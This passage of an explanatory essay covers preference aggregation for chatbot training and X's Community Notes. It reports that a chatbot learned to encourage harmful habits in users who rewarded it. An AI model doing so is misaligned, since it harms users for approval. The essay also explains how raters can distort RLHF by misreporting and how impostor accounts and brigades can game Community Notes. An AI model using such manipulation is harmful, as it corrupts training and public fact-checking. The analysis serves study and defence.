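If the option with the most votes wins, the chatbot will refuse. But the 15 people in the middle can get a result they prefer by pretending to want free answers, which then win by 55 to 45.

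One of several ways around the theorem is to use an order that the options share. The three options here run from most to least cautious, and if everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, the company can choose the median favourite. The 50th and 51st people in that order both want a warning, so the warning wins and nobody can get a result they like better by lying. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents this as the standard way around the theorem. It fails when people's preferences don't follow a single order, for example if someone thinks a warning is useless clutter and prefers either extreme to it.

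A majority vote between two options is also strategyproof. A company could therefore divide a long document into separate yes-or-no questions, but this works only if people's views on one question don't depend on how the others are decided. For example, someone may accept a chatbot answering questions about drug doses only if it must also give a warning. Separate votes can also produce a combination that everyone likes less than another.

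The company could also draw one ballot at random and adopt that person's favourite. Nobody would then have a reason to lie about their preferences, but few people would want to set a safety policy that way.

The theorem shows only that some situation exists in which a voter would gain from manipulation, not that manipulation is common or easy. A strategyproof rule also doesn't stop a Sybil attack, because someone with 500 fake accounts can cast 500 sincere votes for the result they want.

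### How misreporting can distort training

A group of people who train a chatbot with their preferences face the same temptation. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a simple example, which becomes easier to follow with invented people. A programmer cares only about detail, and a lonely user cares only about warmth. The chatbot can learn to give one of two kinds of answer:

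| | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the programmer lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, training favours answer A because it has the higher total. But the programmer can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Answer A then seems to give the programmer 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its total falls to 0.5. Training switches to answer B, which raises the programmer's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the lonely user's from 0.5 to 0.

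The programmer only has to vote against warm answers whenever they appear, and the training method infers the dislike without anyone typing in these numbers. A method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied person can be manipulated in the same way, since people can gain by pretending to be unhappy.

The damage is much worse in another of the paper's examples. One person slightly prefers an answer that has a lot of some quality nobody cares about, so that person claims to care about the quality intensely. The chatbot then gives an answer that is almost worthless to the group. But in this example, the liar can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A cap on how strongly one person's preferences can count would weaken the attack, though it wouldn't stop the programmer's lie.

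### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and a later version that allows for chance, to prove that any strategyproof training method with k people will in some case achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total benefit. That is a loss of at least about 90% with ten people and 99% with 100.

Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. All ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, so choosing it would give a total benefit of 9.9. But a strategyproof method has to follow one person's wishes, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick one of these procedures at random. Following one person gives a total of about 1, and two options fixed in advance will usually not include the shared second choice if there are enough alternatives.

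People's preferences rarely produce this worst case, but it means that no training method can be both strategyproof and good for every possible group.

The researchers get around this result by restricting the problem. They assume that a chatbot's answers have a known set of qualities, that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of these, and that training can change any quality without affecting the rest. Their method then has four steps:

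1. Estimate from each person's votes how much that person values each quality.
2. Work out a margin of error for each estimate.
3. For each quality, take the median across people.
4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

If the estimates were perfect, nobody could gain by lying, for the same reason that exaggeration doesn't move a median. In practice, estimates contain errors, so a small incentive to lie remains. The possible gain is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

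The limit on the loss of quality is less encouraging. Leaving out some constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, it is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More people reduce the first term but increase the second. With 100 people and ten qualities, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons from each person. The formula gives an upper limit, so many fewer comparisons might be enough in practice. But the method suits a small panel of paid raters better than the public, most of whom rate a chatbot rarely or never.

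The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part. This is reasonable when opinion is roughly symmetrical but can fail badly otherwise. Suppose 60 people mildly dislike jokes, at −1, and 40 love them, at +4. The average is +1, so jokes increase the total benefit, but the method would remove them because the median is −1. Adding more people with the same split of opinion wouldn't help, because the median ignores how strongly people feel, which is also why exaggeration is useless.

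Another approach is to train the aggregation rule instead of relying on proofs. Developers search for the lie that would benefit each participant most, then adjust the rule until even that lie gains very little. Researchers have mostly tried this on auctions. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of such methods, An and Du (2026) warn that the search can miss the best lie. A rule that looks safe in testing may then fail against someone who searches harder.

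### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting takes account of how strongly people feel. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, developed it in the 2010s. Voters spend credits on votes, and casting n votes on one question costs n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four.

The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, the third 5 more, and so on. A person who thinks each vote is worth 10 credits will stop at five votes, since the fifth costs 9 and the sixth would cost 11. A person who values each vote at 20 credits will stop at ten. So someone who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes, and exaggerating costs more than it is worth. In the example with jokes, the 40 people who love them would win by 160 votes to 60 if everyone voted in proportion to their feelings.

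This prevents one rich or determined person from winning easily, but by design it gives a passionate minority a chance to win. Whether that is good depends on the minority, which could be disabled users who need a feature that others find slightly annoying, or a company's employees voting on a rule about their own product.

Quadratic voting also depends heavily on real identities. If votes cost money, a person who spends $100 under one name gets ten votes. Split among 100 fake accounts, the same money buys 100 votes, because each account buys only a first vote, which costs $1. This defeats the purpose of the rising price. If the organiser instead gives each account 100 free credits, the fake accounts can cast 1,000 votes against an honest person's ten, the same 100-to-1 advantage they would have in an ordinary poll.

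Real people can do something similar by cooperating, and an identity check wouldn't catch them. Ten friends who buy one vote each pay $10 in total for ten votes that would cost one of them $100.

### Serving each person separately

A different response is to stop combining preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on everyone's preferences produces a chatbot for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single chatbot will disappoint many of them whichever style it uses. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on writing and classification tasks, and points to methods that let one processor serve thousands of slightly different versions of a model.

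Personalisation would also protect against manipulation better than any voting rule, because it would remove much of the reason to manipulate feedback. If a user's ratings affect only that user's chatbot, colluders can't change anyone else's, and false ratings would only make their own chatbots less useful to them.

But personalisation can make honest feedback more dangerous. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. A personal chatbot that learns from its own user's approval could do the same to anyone who likes agreement. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of manipulation and of locking people into their present views. Faults would also be harder to notice than those in the GPT-4o update, because each might affect only one person's chatbot.

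Gârbacea therefore wants to limit how a chatbot adapts to its user. It should adjust its tone, level of detail and format, and take more care when it adapts on sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection for other people should stay the same for everyone. This division seems sensible, but people will disagree about where the boundaries lie, such as whether a refusal to discuss drug doses is a safety rule or an excessively cautious tone. Gârbacea says transparent public deliberation should settle such questions, which brings back the problem of combining people's views.

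People also care what a chatbot tells others. A parent may want it to refuse to help any teenager buy drugs, and almost everyone wants it to refuse to help strangers build bombs. Stanford's chapter calls these "nosy" preferences and uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show how they complicate personal choice.

Sen imagined a prude, a libertine and a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, the prude refuses and the libertine reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. So letting people choose for themselves can lead to a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

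The prude has no good claim to decide what the libertine reads, or what sense of humour the libertine's chatbot has. But other people have an obvious interest in whether a chatbot helps someone make a bomb. Personalisation can therefore reduce the number of questions a company has to settle collectively, but the remaining questions are often the ones people most want to influence.

### Which rules are in use

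The modified median has the clearest record of real use among rules that limit each person's influence. Tournesol uses it to rank videos, so this is only indirect evidence about how such a rule would work in training a chatbot. Personalisation is much more widespread. ChatGPT, for instance, can draw on a user's past conversations and lets people adjust its warmth.

There is no public evidence that a major chatbot company uses quadratic voting or a strategyproof training method. Companies rarely publish how they combine ratings, so some may trim them or cap each user's share without saying so. Companies commonly use preference tuning on pairwise choices, which under idealised conditions works like a Borda count. An and Du point out that a company can adopt a voting rule this way without meaning to choose one.

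## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

A bridging rule gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, whereas a median weighs votes the same however often the voters agree with each other. Polis uses a bridging rule to score statements, and Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, uses one on a much larger scale.

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports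 that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. X now also trains AI models on the ratings.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

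- The average is the general tendency to call notes helpful.
- The rater term is higher for people who are generous with their ratings.
- The note term is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The product raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

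The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings, not from self-reported politics. It gives similar numbers to people who rate the same notes similarly.

Under the basic limits in its published algorithm, X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). X has added further checks over the years.

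The fitting also penalises large values, and penalises a large note term five times as heavily as a large viewpoint value. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that this makes the algorithm explain as much as it can by viewpoint. A note gets a high note term only when viewpoint can't account for its support.

### Two notes with the same average rating

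Suppose that raters on one side all have a viewpoint of 0.5, those on the other side have −0.5, and nobody is unusually generous or strict. Let the average be 0.17, which is roughly what the algorithm finds in the real data. Two notes each get 100 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Side one, "helpful" ratings | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| Side two, "helpful" ratings | 0 of 10 | 45 of 50 |
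| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Note viewpoint | 1.0 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Shown to the public | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula has to produce 1 for side one and 0 for side two. If we ignore the small effect of the penalty, this requires a viewpoint of 1 and a note term of 0.33. Note B has a viewpoint of 0, so its note term is 0.90 − 0.17 = 0.73.

In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.17, and the note viewpoint is the gap between those rates. The number of raters on each side affects neither. If 900 more people from side one approve of note A, its average rating rises to 0.99 but its note term stays at 0.33. This is why a one-sided campaign has so much trouble getting a note published.

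Hiding a note is much easier. If 63 more people from side one reject note B, that side's approval falls from 90% to just under 40%. The gap between the sides then exceeds 50 points, which hides the note. So bridging stops either side from imposing a note on the other, but gives each side something close to a veto.

"Agreement" also doesn't have to mean that most people on each side find a note helpful. A note that 85% of one side and 40% of the other find helpful would pass both tests.

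### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of notes are stuck in the category "Needs More Ratings", a share that has been fairly stable for three years.

Disagreement is only part of the reason. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes in this category had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. If that proportion applies to the 88%, about 48% of all notes had too few raters, and about 40% had enough raters but too little agreement. More raters would help the first group, but perhaps not the second.

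Successful notes often come late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. X holds every note back for at least 30 minutes, and for up to three hours if a model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. Delay matters because posts spread mostly early on. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that posts receive about 50% fewer reposts when a note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it arrives after about 48 hours.

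X has tried to reduce the problem. It began to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X is also working on notifications for people who interacted with a post before its note appeared. These would reach some of the people a late note misses, but not those who only read the post.

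The requirement fails most clearly on divisive subjects. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a rumour spread that officials had rigged the count. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made this claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, citing sources such as the county's results page. X showed none of the 60, even though most of the accurate ones had plenty of ratings.

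In *The trust consensus paradox*, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% of the sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. ISD suggests that people may trust Community Notes partly because it stays out of controversies. If so, loosening the rule to publish more notes could reduce the trust that makes them useful.

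### Campaigns to take notes down

X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had displayed 10% of them and later stopped showing 30.2% of those. Notes received many more ratings once they were visible, and people whose views resembled the note author's became more supportive while people with opposing views became more hostile. Notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors.

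Nearly a third of displayed notes later disappear. Much of this is probably ordinary disagreement from people who hadn't seen the note before, but some people have organised campaigns to rate notes as unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to do this to one note. The note had gained helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. One case can't prove that the appeal worked, since so many notes disappear anyway, but only a tiny fraction of the subscribers would have had to respond for it to work.

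Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* has stronger evidence because it covers many notes. A coordinated network appears to have caused an unusually large fall in visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. Nobody has established who ran it. In the United States, The Federalist's *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024) accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of a similar effort. The Federalist is partisan, and its quotation from one user of a campaign chat server is weak evidence that volunteers did much.

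### How many saboteurs it takes

Truong and colleagues used simulations to estimate how large a hostile group would have to be. They ran X's published algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings, spread in a realistic pattern across 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm hid 30% to 40% of the notes that deserved to appear. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it hid only 1.3%. The two tests differed in other ways, but sparse ratings in the first probably explain much of the gap.

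The researchers then added saboteurs who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. A coordinated group that attacked only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them, and had almost no effect on other notes. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

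To filter out bad raters, X ignores people whose ratings match the eventual outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this worked when saboteurs were rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings began to look accurate.

About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so sabotaging the whole programme with 5% of raters would take roughly 58,000 people working together. An attack on particular notes is more realistic. The notes in Chuai and colleagues' data averaged about 80 ratings each, so a few dozen hostile raters could make up a large share of the ratings on one note.

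### Posing as a member of the other side

Because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, people can fake a viewpoint. An attacker from one side could spend weeks rating notes as the other side would, then support a note that the other side dislikes.

In the earlier example, eleven impostors on side two could get note A published, although 900 extra supporters from side one couldn't. The impostors would raise side two's approval from 0 of 10 to 11 of 21, or 52%. The gap between the sides would fall to 48 points and the note term would rise to 0.59, enough to pass both tests. So few impostors can do this because the rule gives so much weight to support from an unexpected side.

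The attacker has to build a believable history for each account, and every rating in that history helps the other side a little. But fake accounts are cheap, and AI could do the rating. Indicator reports that the pro-Conservative network seems to have worked out how to manipulate the consensus requirement, so people outside universities have probably thought of this attack too.

Since March 2025, X has treated a sudden burst of ratings as one sign that a note's status may be unstable. A burst can delay a note by up to three hours, but the ordinary formula still determines its final status. Impostors who spread out their ratings wouldn't produce a burst.

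### Judging raters by their agreement with the result

X also tries to keep bad raters out by rewarding people whose ratings match a note's final status. Since September 2022, a contributor's "Rating Impact" has gone up when a rating matches that status and down when it doesn't. Newcomers need a Rating Impact of 5 before they can write notes, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Writers lose that right if at least three of their five latest notes end up as "Not Helpful". Alimohammadi and colleagues call this consensus-based auditing.

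X's filter discards ratings from people who agree with fewer than two-thirds of the verdicts on notes. This excludes people who keep rating badly, and it means that someone who opens an account to vandalise notes must first rate sensibly for a while. But the filter can't distinguish vandals from honest people who disagree with the verdicts, so it also discards the ratings of a careful contributor who agrees with 60% of them.

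Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that people had begun to vote strategically. They compared ratings from before and after October 2022, dividing raters into a majority and a minority by viewpoint:

- The majority's share of raters rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the remaining minority moved closer to the centre.
- Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
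- The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

These changes fit the theory that people in the minority were hiding their real opinions or avoiding arguments they expected to lose. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same month as the researchers' cut-off date, the programme soon opened to a much larger public, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer, which is what X wanted, but greater fairness does not explain the decline in minority ratings on controversial notes as easily.

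The rule penalizes dissent less than a simple majority test would, because only notes that reach a verdict affect a person's score, and most bitterly disputed notes do not reach one. But people can still lose standing for honest dissent, even when most of their own side agrees with them. If a note passes with 85% support on one side and 40% on the other, the 60% who objected are all penalized. It's unclear how much this changes what people do.

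Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are more predictable. Their method fits the usual formula, then measures how much each person's ratings differ from its predictions. If one rater's squared errors average 0.04 and another's 0.16, the first rater counts four times as much. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, because the formula already accounts for viewpoint.

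On past data, the new weights reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by about 6%. Better prediction doesn't show that the method would choose more accurate notes or resist attacks. A brigade that always votes along party lines is very predictable, so the new weights might increase its influence.

### AI writers trained on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while people still decide which ones appear. The models would then learn from the ratings, a process the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

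A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by telling a user what they already believe. A bridging rule is a better reward signal in this respect, because it gives little credit to a note that flatters one side. But bridging needs many people to rate the same text, and usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. To train a chatbot this way, a company would have to show the same answers to people with different views, or train a reward model to predict how each side would react.

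X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The largest, called the Community Writer, belongs to X itself, and Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's chatbot, research the post and write drafts. One of them has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
3. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval.
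4. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 it wrote about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 earned helpful status. These made up 52% of all helpful notes on X but used only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because the system deletes weak notes early. By September, X was showing 86% more new notes a day than a year earlier, from human and AI writers combined.

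That is a large practical success, though it doesn't show how much the training on ratings contributed. About 9% of the system's notes, including deleted ones, reach "helpful" status. DiResta points out that this rate is similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some prolific human writers. The system's main advantages seem to be volume and speed.

The system also chooses posts, drafts and deletions by predicting what raters will like, and Miller and colleagues evaluate it mostly by what raters liked. They don't report whether its notes are more accurate. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had a similar weakness, although approval from both sides is harder to get than one user's.

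X's limits on AI writers may strengthen the tendency to avoid difficult subjects. A bot may submit 50 notes a day if its helpful notes, minus its unhelpful ones, make up 10% of its recent total, and 500 a day if they make up 20%. Notes with at least ten ratings but no verdict count against the bot. A bot that kept correcting the Los Angeles rumour would therefore have been allowed fewer notes on other subjects.

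People outside X have struggled to compete. DiResta built a bot to correct election rumours and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many government websites block automated visitors, and searching X costs outsiders money. Raters might not approve even an accurate, neutral note.

By September 2026, X's six accounts were writing 55% of all helpful notes and more than 90% of notes by AI writers. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it gave to users. Raters can still reject anything X's models write, but they can approve only notes that someone has proposed. Miller and colleagues interpret the many posts with only AI notes as a sign that people felt no need to write their own. People may also have given up because the AI proposed a note first, as it did on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed one.

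### Whether agreement tracks truth

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on the subject that researchers have checked most carefully. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. The study covered only that topic and came out before X allowed AI writers, so it doesn't show how accurate AI-written notes are, and these now make up about half of the notes people see.

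Results look much worse in Truong and colleagues' simulations, where 30% to 40% of published notes were unhelpful even under favourable conditions. The two results are compatible, because an accurate note can still be unhelpful, for instance if it corrects a detail that nobody cares about. The simulations also rely on invented raters, so the study of real notes is better evidence about accuracy.

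Published notes also appear to change behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Truong and colleagues warn that the evidence is weaker for the first hours after a post goes up, when most notes haven't yet appeared.

Agreement across viewpoints is therefore fairly good evidence that a note is sound, but lack of agreement is very poor evidence that a note is wrong. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed one, and arguments among people in Los Angeles didn't make the county's published results doubtful. *Community Notes by X*, an essay on an online forum, similarly argues that consensus between left and right is only a stand-in for quality, and a bad one for many subjects. A note containing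 a mistake that both sides share would also pass easily.
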